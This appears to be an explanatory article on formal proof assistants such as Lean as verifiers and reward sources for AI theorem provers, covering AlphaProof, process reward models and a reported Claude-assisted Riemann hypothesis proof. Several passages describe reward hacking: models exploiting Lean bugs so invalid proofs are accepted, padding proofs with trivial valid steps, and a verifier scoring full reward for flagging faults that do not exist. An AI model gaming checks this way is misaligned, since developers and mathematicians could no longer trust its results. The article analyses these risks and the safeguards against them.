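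| Tactic | What it does | Remaining goals |
|---|---|---|
| have h₂ : abs (x - 2) = -(x - 2) | Proposes a new fact, h₂, to prove first | abs(x − 2) = −(x − 2), then x − p = 2 − 2p |
| apply abs_of_neg | Applies a library theorem: if a is negative, abs(a) = −a | x − 2 < 0, then x − p = 2 − 2p |
| linarith | Proves the first goal from x < 2 by linear arithmetic | x − p = 2 − 2p |
| rw h₁ at h₂ | Replaces abs(x − 2) with p in h₂, which becomes p = −(x − 2) | x − p = 2 − 2p |
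| linarith | Proves the last goal from h₂ by linear arithmetic | None |

*"abs" stands for the absolute value.*

The first tactic took some invention, because the equation in h₂ doesn't appear in the problem.

An invalid tactic produces an error and leaves the goals unchanged. For example, the second tactic would fail if it used the library theorem for positive numbers, abs(a) = a, because that theorem doesn't match the goal. A false claim may not produce an error right away. If the model had started by introducing the claim that abs(x − 2) = x − 2, Lean would have accepted the tactic, since a proof can introduce any claim as a new goal to be proved. But this goal would be false for every x below 2, so no later tactics could prove it. A tactic can also fail on a true goal. Calling linarith at the start would produce an error, because linarith doesn't use the definition of absolute value.

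Tactics are programs and may have bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them to decide whether a proof is correct. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), tactics build a "proof term", a data structure containing the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A core program called the kernel then checks that term.

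OpenAI's published code uses Lean 3, which puts a proof between the words "begin" and "end". Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, released the current version, Lean 4, in September 2023. Lean 4 doesn't accept Lean 3 syntax, but goals and tactics work the same way.

### What an accepted proof shows

When a proof assistant accepts a finished proof, it gives an outcome signal, a single verdict on the whole attempt. Unlike a correct final answer, acceptance guarantees that every inference is valid, so a model can't pass by claiming that there are "2 days in a day" and then reaching the right number. An unfamiliar step passes if it is valid, although the model's outputs may still become less varied for other reasons, as He and colleagues found.

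Lean checks that a step is valid but doesn't measure whether it is useful. If the model stopped halfway through the example to prove that x is less than 3, Lean would accept the step, which is true but irrelevant. If training rewards the accepted proof as a whole, this step gets as much credit as h₂, which the proof needs. When a proof fails, Lean reports where the error occurred, but the decisive mistake may have come earlier, as with the false claim about abs(x − 2). Lean doesn't estimate likelihood or progress, so the problem of credit assignment remains.

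A proof assistant doesn't measure the quality of the mathematics either. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* similarly requires AI-written proofs to be correct and pass an automatic check, but not to be readable.

### Expert iteration

The model behind OpenAI's example learned by expert iteration, in which a model searches for proofs, trains on the ones it finds and then searches again. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, describe the procedure. Their model had 774 million parameters and learned two tasks:

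- Given the current goals, propose the next tactic.
- Given the current goals, estimate how many more tactics the proof needs.

The search uses the value estimate from the second task to decide which goals to work on first. A search could expand up to 512 sets of goals and try eight tactics on each. If it found a proof, the team added the proof's tactics to the training data, along with the number of tactics each proved goal had needed. Goals the search had visited without proving became examples of "no proof found", although some may have been provable.

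The reward came from Lean accepting or rejecting a proof, which determined which searches became training data. A failed search contributed nothing to that data, even if many of its steps were sound. Partial progress affected only the value estimate, which could steer a search towards goals that seemed close to a proof.

The model therefore needed problems that it could already solve some of the time. Polu and colleagues gave it about 25,000 statements from Mathlib, 5,600 computer-generated inequalities and 327 exercises they had translated into Lean by hand. They supplied no proofs for the inequalities or exercises. Repeated searching without retraining solved none of the inequalities at the hardest level, while expert iteration solved six. This is good evidence that the training helped in a way that extra attempts did not.

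OpenAI's headline result was an improvement from 29.3% to 41.2% on the validation half of miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in formal language. Both figures are based on eight attempts per problem. The gain on the test half was smaller.

| Half of miniF2F | Earlier published system | Before the repeated rounds | After the repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 29.3% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
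| Test | 29.2% | 31.1% | 34.5% |

About half of the main reported gain came before the repeated rounds began, and the earlier system used a different search setup. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, since AlphaProof later solved 99.6% of a corrected version of the test half.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, combines a 3-billion-parameter neural network with a search modelled on AlphaZero, the company's system for chess and Go. The network takes the current goals as input, proposes tactics and estimates how many more are needed to finish the proof.

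Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a shorter proof has a higher return. If a tactic splits a goal into several, the return counts only the longest branch. For example, suppose one tactic creates two goals that need two and five more tactics. The return is −6, counting one tactic for the split and five for the longer branch. A useful tactic and a pointless one earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't judge individual steps. But padding a proof never raises the return, as it can when a reward adds up positive step scores.

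At each point, the search picks the tactic with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (visits to this tactic + 1)

- Q is higher when the proof seems nearer to completion. It equals γ^(T − 1), where T is the estimated number of tactics left and γ is a discount factor.
- P is the probability that the network gives the tactic, after an adjustment.
- c sets how much the search explores. "Total visits" counts how often the search has tried any tactic from this point.

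With γ at 0.9 (an invented value), Q is 0.81 if three tactics remain and 0.39 if ten remain. The second term favours tactics that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Lean runs each proposed tactic, and the search discards those that fail. If a proof splits into several goals, the search prioritises the one that looks hardest, because the proof needs all of them.

When a search succeeds, the network trains on the tactics in the proof and on the number of steps remaining at each point. Hubert and colleagues filter out failed attempts, so the network does not train on the valid steps in them. To get enough problems, they had a language model translate about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but an inaccurate statement can still be useful for training. AlphaProof also tried to disprove statements and learned from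 the successful disproofs.

On a very hard problem, every attempt may fail, leaving nothing to learn from. AlphaProof addresses this with test-time training. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof runs its whole training loop on them before returning to the original. This indirectly rewards partial progress, because AlphaProof can sometimes prove an easier variant before it can prove the original.

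The table shows how the share of problems solved rose with computation per problem. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Method | Computation per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems | Putnam test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

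The Putnam is an undergraduate competition, and the IMO set leaves out geometry. The result in the last row used 1,000 times as much computation as the one in the second, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning from variants. AlphaProof also proved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 IMO, after two to three days of test-time training on each. With test-time training, it solved 20.3% of the past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

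### Whole proofs and single tactics

Many other systems write a complete proof before Lean checks any of it. In an experiment by He and colleagues, for example, a proof that failed on its last tactic received no more reward than one that failed on its first.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a later version of the model that He and colleagues started from, mixes explanations in ordinary language with formal proof. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning to break theorems into subgoals. Lean can check the proof of one subgoal while the others are still missing, so partial progress can be recognised. Hubert and colleagues list its results as 88.9% on the test half of miniF2F and 5.3% on their Putnam problems. AlphaProof did much better on the Putnam problems even with two TPU-minutes per problem, though it had also received an enormous amount of training.

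Lean FRO's history of the project shows how quickly the field has moved since. In July 2025, ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver-medal level at the IMO, and Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus and its proofs of nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. General-purpose models now contribute to formal mathematics too. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped improve a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, and the result has a Lean formalisation.

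Lean can also supply a reward for every tactic. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines Lean's check of each tactic with its check of the complete proof, so Lean takes the place of a PRM. Valid steps in a failed proof can then earn a reward. But Lean also accepts tactics that propose false statements or prove irrelevant ones. If each valid tactic earned a fixed bonus, a model could increase its reward by proving trivial facts, much as Gao and colleagues' model earned rewards for filler.

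### Checking the steps of an ordinary solution

People usually want solutions in ordinary language, so researchers have tried to apply formal checking to those. One idea is to have the model write its reasoning in words and then a full Lean proof of it. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tested this on two sets of logic problems. Only 13.77% of attempts on one set and 4.35% on the other earned the formal reward. The successful proofs were typically a single automatic tactic that had little to do with the written reasoning, so they gave no information about its steps. Training this way made both the final answers and the reasoning worse than training with outcome rewards alone.

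Formalising one step at a time is easier. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, had GPT-4o translate each step of a solution into a Lean statement that would justify it. If a step rearranges an inequality, the old inequality becomes the assumption and the new one becomes the goal. A theorem-proving model with 7 billion parameters then tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. Each step ends up in one of four states:

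- It needs no check, because it only repeats or summarises something.
- The translation into Lean failed.
- The translation succeeded and the prover found a proof.
- The translation succeeded but the prover found no proof.

The prover proved 81.2% of 30,809 translated statements, ranging from 72.3% in geometry to 82.1% in number theory. These figures leave out every step in the first two states, so they don't measure the share of all reasoning steps that Lean can check. Geometry and combinatorics can be awkward to express in Lean, so the share of steps that reach the prover probably varies by subject.

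A very small neural network takes the sequence of states as input, and the program scores the solution by combining the network's output with the score from an ordinary PRM. The table shows the accuracy of best-of-5 selection on 500 MATH problems.

| Model that wrote the solutions | PRM alone | Lean states alone | PRM + ORM | PRM + Lean states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 55.1% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
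| Llama 3 8B | 34.7% | 33.0% | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 49.7% | 48.2% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

Selecting solutions by their Lean states alone worked slightly worse than using the PRM. Adding the Lean states to the PRM helped with all four models, but adding an ORM instead gave part of the benefit. For Llama 3.1, Lean's advantage over the ORM was only 0.4 percentage points, or two problems. The method also needed four to eight times as many language-model queries as a PRM. Liu and colleagues call this an obstacle to using the method for rewards in reinforcement learning, which they didn't try.

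### Why an unproved step may still be true

A proof shows that the formal statement is true, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is false. The prover may have run out of attempts, or the translation may have turned a correct step into a statement that nobody could prove, for example by leaving out the assumption that a number is positive.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 translated steps are valid (an invented split), and that the prover proves 90% of the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. It then proves 81% of the steps, about the same share as in *Safe*. But 90 of the 190 unproved steps are valid, so treating unproved steps as wrong would be a mistake almost half the time. This is why *Safe* lets a network learn how much each state should count.

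To show that a formal statement is false, the prover has to prove its negation, as AlphaProof does. Even then, the proof shows that the original step is wrong only if the translation was accurate.

Some simpler forms of logic avoid the problem because a program can settle every case. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, use a solver called Z3 in this way. To test a step, Z3 looks for a situation in which the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. The step is invalid if such a situation exists and valid otherwise.

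One example starts from three premises: A is true, A implies B, and B implies C. A model correctly derives B, then derives C but cites "A implies B" instead of "B implies C". Z3 rejects the step because B and "A implies B" can both be true while C is false. Checking only the final answer would miss this error, since C does follow from the original premises.

### Training a grader on formal verdicts

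For their method, FoVer, Kamoi and colleagues had language models write solutions directly in formal notation, rather than translating ordinary solutions into it. They labelled the steps using Z3 for logic problems and the proof assistant Isabelle for grade-school mathematics. They then trained two PRMs on the resulting 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong.

The PRMs also improved at grading steps written in ordinary language. On ProcessBench, the chance that a PRM scored a randomly chosen correct step above a wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for a Llama model and from 76% to 86% for a Qwen model. The gain in choosing solutions was much smaller. When the PRMs picked the best of seven solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% for the Llama model and from 64.8% to 66.2% for the Qwen model.

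*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to harder proofs. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family writes each step twice, once in words and once in Lean, without seeing feedback from Lean. If the Lean proof fails, a second model decides whether the first failure is a mathematical error or only a coding problem, and it may try once to repair a coding problem. Steps before the first mathematical error get the label "correct", and the step with the error and all later ones get "incorrect". The team started with about 17,800 theorems and kept 10,634 proofs, with 152,005 step labels.

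Separating mathematical errors from coding problems was difficult. The team had another Claude model judge samples of the failed steps without seeing their labels. The model rated between 77% and 93% of the steps in the coding categories as sound, so the team removed those proofs. But it also rated 13 of 30 steps as sound in each of the two largest mathematical categories, which the team kept and which account for about half of the remaining wrong proofs. If these ratings are right, many steps labeled "incorrect" are valid, and a grader trained on them may reject valid steps too often. The "correct" labels look more reliable, since the model disagreed with the label on only one of 52 proofs that had passed.

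The team used these labels to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning and then grade each step. They also trained a copy of the model on the human labels in PRM800K for the same number of updates.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
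| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

*Each benchmark has its own measure of accuracy, so scores are comparable only within a row.*

The Lean labels gave better results than PRM800K on four of the five benchmarks. The largest gain was on LeanPRM-Bench, which the team built with the same procedure and proof-writing models as the training data, so the other four are a better test. PRM800K was clearly better on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, whereas Lean rejects any step with a gap in its proof.

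Given 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the grader trained on Lean labels picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K grader and 32.4% for random choice. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using their grader as a source of rewards, but they didn't train a policy with it. They also didn't train a grader on the same proofs with labels from an AI judge, so some of the improvement may come from training on full proofs rather than from Lean's labels.

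## How do proof assistants compare with human and AI graders?

Many proofs have no final answer to look up, so somebody or something has to check the argument itself. A human expert can read it, an AI grader can read it and write an assessment, or someone can translate it into a formal language for a proof assistant to check. Each option has its own weaknesses:

| | Human experts | AI graders | Proof assistants |
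|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting an invalid proof | Can happen, especially with long proofs | Common on hard problems | Very rare; requires a bug or a hidden assumption |
| Rejecting a valid proof | Can happen; experts may also reach no verdict | Common enough to matter on long proofs | Routine until somebody has formalised every detail |
| Coverage | Any field with enough qualified readers | Anything in ordinary language, but less reliable on harder proofs | Any field whose definitions exist in the formal language |
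| Time | Up to years for a very long proof | Usually minutes | Often minutes to check, but days to years to formalise |
| Unfamiliar methods | Acceptable if somebody takes the trouble to understand them | May count against a valid proof | Make no difference |
| What the reader learns | Whether experts are convinced, and often why the proof works | A mark and a critique, either of which may be wrong | That the formal statement follows from the axioms |

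### Human referees

Mathematicians normally accept a proof once experts have read it and found it sound, but very long proofs are difficult to check this way. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express, referees at the journal *Annals of Mathematics* reviewed the proof for years but could not certify all of it. Hales then turned to computer checking. Formalising the proof took about 20 person-years and produced around 500,000 lines of code.

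Some proofs have too few qualified readers. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, asked experts in formalisation to check one of his proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. After half a year, the experts found that the proof was correct.

Human experts can accept unfamiliar methods if they put in the effort. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute recalls two outsiders who solved problems close to his field when he was a mathematician. Both proofs were unreadable, but mathematicians worked through them and settled whether they were correct. Rute says both theorems were fairly obscure, which made it easier to take the proofs seriously. These two cases don't show how many valid proofs by outsiders were never read.

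Experts who finish reading a proof may still disagree about it. They disagreed about the first mistake in roughly 30% of the solutions collected for ProcessBench. They probably agree more often on whether a proof is valid at all, but research proofs are far longer than those solutions, which could make disagreement more common.

### AI graders

An AI grader can start on a long proof immediately. In November 2026, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written its roughly 900 pages without AI and shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people then used AI to find possible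 problems in the argument. This suggests that AI graders can help people with proofs too long to read quickly. The test wasn't demanding, though, because Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

An AI grader's criticism is also easier to confirm than its approval, because a mathematician can check just the line it flagged instead of reading the whole proof. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, more than a fifth of the olympiad solutions that GPT-5 approved contained a wrong step.

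DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses an AI grader to train a model, called the prover, to write proofs in ordinary language. The grader, called the verifier, looks for faults in each proof and gives it a mark. DeepSeek trained the verifier on proofs that human experts had marked, and rewarded it more the closer its mark was to theirs.

The verifier can earn that reward in full even when the fault it reports doesn't exist. Suppose a proof has a real mistake on line 12, so the expert gives it a low mark. If the verifier gives the same low mark because it wrongly flags line 4, it still receives the full reward. DeepSeek added a second check to prevent this, in which a model judges whether the reported faults are real. The check is most useful on flawed proofs, because on a valid proof the expert's high mark would already penalise a verifier for reporting a serious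 fault.

The prover's reward depends mainly on the verifier's score. The prover must also assess its own proof, and it gets a higher reward for identifying a mistake than for claiming that a flawed proof is correct. The Bulgarian broadcaster BNT reports that the model reached gold-medal standard on olympiad problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a North American university competition, well above the best human results.

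These scores are evidence that the whole system writes good proofs. They don't measure how often the verifier is wrong, because a strong prover can do well with an imperfect grader. The second check also uses a language model, which may make some of the same mistakes as the verifier. Smaller graders still do poorly on olympiad proofs. One that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on Lean labels in 2026 picked a correct proof only slightly more often than random choice would.

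### What an accepted formal proof leaves open

Lean's kernel checks whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement from the axioms the proof uses. It can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean would accept a proof of "if x is a real number and x² = −1, then there are infinitely many twin primes". No real number has a square of −1, so the claim is true whether or not there are infinitely many twin primes. The impossible assumption is easy to see here, but a long list of definitions and assumptions could hide one.

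Timothy Chow, who also contributed to the forum discussion Rute started, argues that this risk is easier to manage for famous conjectures than for ordinary lemmas, because specialists can agree in advance on the right formal statement of a famous conjecture. For a lemma in a new paper, an average referee may find it very hard to tell whether the Lean version means the same as the written one, even when the author is honest and helpful.

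A Lean proof can also cover a different theorem from the one a reader has in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on the Calderón problem, which asks whether measurements on an object's surface determine its electrical conductivity inside. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof concerns cases in which the measurements don't uniquely determine the conductivity, which may be very irregular. The Lean proof doesn't cover the theorem named in that paper's title, which says that certain smooth conductivities are uniquely determined. A reader who knew only that OpenAI had a Lean proof "on the Calderón problem" could easily confuse the two.

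Another possible mismatch is between the formal proof and the written argument. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and released a Lean proof with it. According to The Indian Express, a later preprint argued that the Lean proof did not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. If the two differ, Lean's check is no evidence for the written reasoning. The mismatch wouldn't make the theorem false, since a theorem can have more than one proof.

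Authors can prevent much of this confusion by saying exactly what Lean checked. *On the number of elite primes* (2026) states that the Lean proof of one of its lemmas differs from the proof in the text. It also lists what is not formalised, including its numerical data and the derivation of certain assumptions from the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Readers can then see which parts still need a human check.

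Added axioms are a separate risk. Mathlib relies on three standard axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a file can declare more, and so assume something instead of proving it. An author can also leave a placeholder where a proof should be, which leaves everything that depends on it unproved. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, which normally exposes both problems. Rute doesn't rule out extra axioms, for example to stand in for an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

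Lean can have bugs. The forum discussion mentions one that a contributor found in the kernel in May 2025, which the developers have since fixed. It also describes invalid proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which relied on a bug in an older version of Lean that could leave a gap in a proof without a warning. Listing the axioms would have revealed the gap. Contributors worried that models trained on Lean's results would find more of these bugs, because an invalid proof that Lean accepts earns the same reward as a valid one. This is reward hacking, as with PRMs, though a proof assistant has far fewer mistakes to exploit.

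Independent checkers reduce the risk from bugs. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Since April 2026, the public Lean Kernel Arena has compared such checkers. Independent checkers help less if their programmers all misunderstood the same rule.

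The last risk is hostile source code. A Lean file is a program, and compiling it can run other code that interferes with the check. In June 2026, Lean FRO launched a tool called Comparator to deal with this and with altered statements. It works roughly as follows:

1. A trusted person writes the target theorem in a separate file and leaves its proof blank.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm.
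3. It exports the finished proof as plain data, without the code that produced it.
4. It checks that the submission proves the target theorem using only permitted axioms, and has a kernel check the exported proof again.

The American Institute of Mathematics has published a file of this kind for a list of problems about the zeta function, including the Riemann hypothesis. The entry for the hypothesis takes one line because it uses a definition already in Mathlib. People still have to check that the target matches what mathematicians mean, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

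Some fields still lack the formal definitions needed to state their open problems in a proof assistant. At the end of 2025, a Google DeepMind collection of formal conjectures needed more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that was not yet in Mathlib. One contributor pointed out that a new definition may also need supporting theorems before anyone can be confident it is correct.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

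Formalising used to be too slow for most new research. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum that a one-page textbook proof could take days or weeks to formalise, even when Lean already had all the necessary definitions. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. Claude was translating a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's existing proof. Soon afterwards, Hales described automatic formalisation as "a practical reality in 2026".

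OpenAI then produced new results faster than people could review them. On 6 October 2026, it released 722 AI-written manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. It withdrew three the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument and a construction, and the other two depended on that construction. According to OpenAI's repository, 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42%, have Lean proofs.

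A human or AI reader can easily miss a sign error in a long calculation. Lean would reject a proof that depended on one, provided somebody had formalised that part of the argument. The other 419 results still need another kind of check. If a referee spent two weeks on each (an invented figure), one person would need about 16 years to review them all. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that researchers should not have to do unpaid checking of proofs that may not even be written for people to read.

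Outside mathematicians have started to fill the gaps. One group of manuscripts concerns a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis says that certain zeros of the zeta function (inputs where it equals zero) all have a real part of exactly 1/2. The weaker results only exclude zeros with a real part beyond a fixed boundary, which is 7/8 in one manuscript and 11/12 in another. Two people soon wrote independent Lean proofs for the 11/12 boundary. One of them, Alex Kontorovich, used a direct argument.

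Human experts also reviewed the 11/12 manuscript. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) cites the mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier work contributed to the result. On 22 October, Dunn said he believed the manuscript was correct, although he and others were still reviewing it. He also thought it was too early to say whether the result would help settle the full hypothesis. The Lean check gave more certainty than Dunn's review, but it can't be used to judge where a result might lead.

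### The Riemann hypothesis

A month later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that he and Claude had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says that he had worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It matters because the zeros determine how far the true number of primes strays from a standard estimate.

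Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean proof, but no conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. The same method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

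The next day, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, endorsed a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities. Mint (2026) quotes it as certifying that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. Between them, the communities and independent mathematicians had checked for each of the main ways in which a formal proof can mislead:

| Possible problem | What the checkers did |
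|---|---|
| The theorem is not the Riemann hypothesis | Used two independent tools to confirm that it matched Mathlib's statement |
| The proof relies on extra assumptions | Confirmed that it uses only the three standard axioms |
| The checker has a bug | Ran Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers |
| The source files contain hostile code | Checked an exported copy that could not run code |

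The match with Mathlib's statement is important because that statement existed before the proof. The journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year earlier. Alpöge and Claude therefore could not have written a definition to make the theorem easier to prove, and specialists had already had time to look for mistakes in the statement.

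Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published detailed records of his checks. He compiled all the files without errors. The independent checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. A third, lean4lean, at first stopped on five files that exceeded its computation limit, but accepted them when he raised the limit. According to Mint, con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and found no errors.

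Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs. That leaves out a possible mistake in the definition, which is unlikely after so much scrutiny. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore very strong, even though nobody has read the whole proof.

The speed of the certification is little guide to how long the same check would have taken for a written proof, because Claude had already done the formalisation and the community only had to verify it. Without a formalisation, checking can be delayed, as with another result announced the same day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes problem without a file of numerical data that one key step needs. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody can fully check that result until they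 release the file.

Lean's documented role in the Riemann case was to check the finished proof. That doesn't show Anthropic used Lean's results as rewards when training Claude.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by December whether to award its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said the rules were written "in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). In the same article, the Fields medallist James Maynard says he is "super excited" that somebody has solved the problem but finds it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He says no human fully understands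 the proof yet.

In his note, Alpöge likewise acknowledges that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he has yet to master much of the mathematics involved. It is doubtful that his work with Claude came to more than 250,000 pages of ordinary text, as several outlets report, because International Business Times reports that he has apologised for a joke about that figure.

### Is a proof enough if nobody can read it?

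Mathematicians now disagree about what a verified but unreadable proof is worth. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, set out one side of the argument in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, six weeks before Alpöge's announcement. He argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimising for it blindly has become "actively harmful" to mathematics in the long term. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore an area but are not the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, so reaching it too quickly may leave the alternatives unexplored.

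Tao applied the same argument to the Riemann proof. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it, and he compared the approach to strip-mining. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects similar reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said mathematics is about asking why something is true, and this proof doesn't answer that question. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have prepared an understandable account before announcing the result.

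However, some uses of a theorem don't require anyone to understand its proof. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof settles that assumption for all of them. For example, one theorem in *On the number of elite primes* assumes an estimate for how primes are distributed, which follows from the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. If Alpöge's proof of that version is correct, the theorem no longer depends on an unproved conjecture, even if its authors never read his code.

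An unreadable proof may also become readable later. Researchers who studied OpenAI's earlier proof of the weaker hypothesis found many familiar ideas in it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said it used things people had "toyed with" but not managed to put together. Maynard thinks the full proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. In his note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he finds one of Claude's ideas especially surprising, about how many times to repeat a standard construction called a theta lift. He presents this idea as something other mathematicians can appreciate now.

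In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, Tao says that the amount of automation people can usefully employ is roughly proportional to how strict their verification is. By that standard, Lean makes much more automation acceptable. He has also suggested building libraries of rough, automatically generated proofs for people to improve, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports. He mainly objects to stopping once the proof has passed.

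The Riemann case also weakens Lightman and colleagues' hope that rewarding individual steps would make reasoning easier to follow. Every inference in Alpöge's proof passed a stricter check than any human labeller could apply, yet the proof as a whole is unreadable. Valid steps don't make an argument readable unless somebody also selects for readability. Lean can't measure readability, so developers who want to reward it need a human or AI grader, both of which make errors.

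Mathematicians have already begun writing shorter accounts. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the methods, and Sernau, another contributor, simplified the argument. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, built on their work in a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which explains how a statement about all the zeros can follow from a single inequality about primes.

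MeteoWeb describes the main steps. Holtz takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, giving the sample at j⁴ a weight of 4j³. She proves that the hypothesis is true if the total grows no faster than about T^(2+ε) for every positive ε, where T sets the range of the sum. A single zero off the line would make the sum swing above that limit.

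Holtz's note doesn't prove that the sum stays within the limit, which is the hardest part. It relies on the full Lean proof for that. A mathematician can now read why the inequality would settle the hypothesis, but still has to rely on the checkers to know that the inequality holds. Holtz wrote the note with help from ChatGPT.
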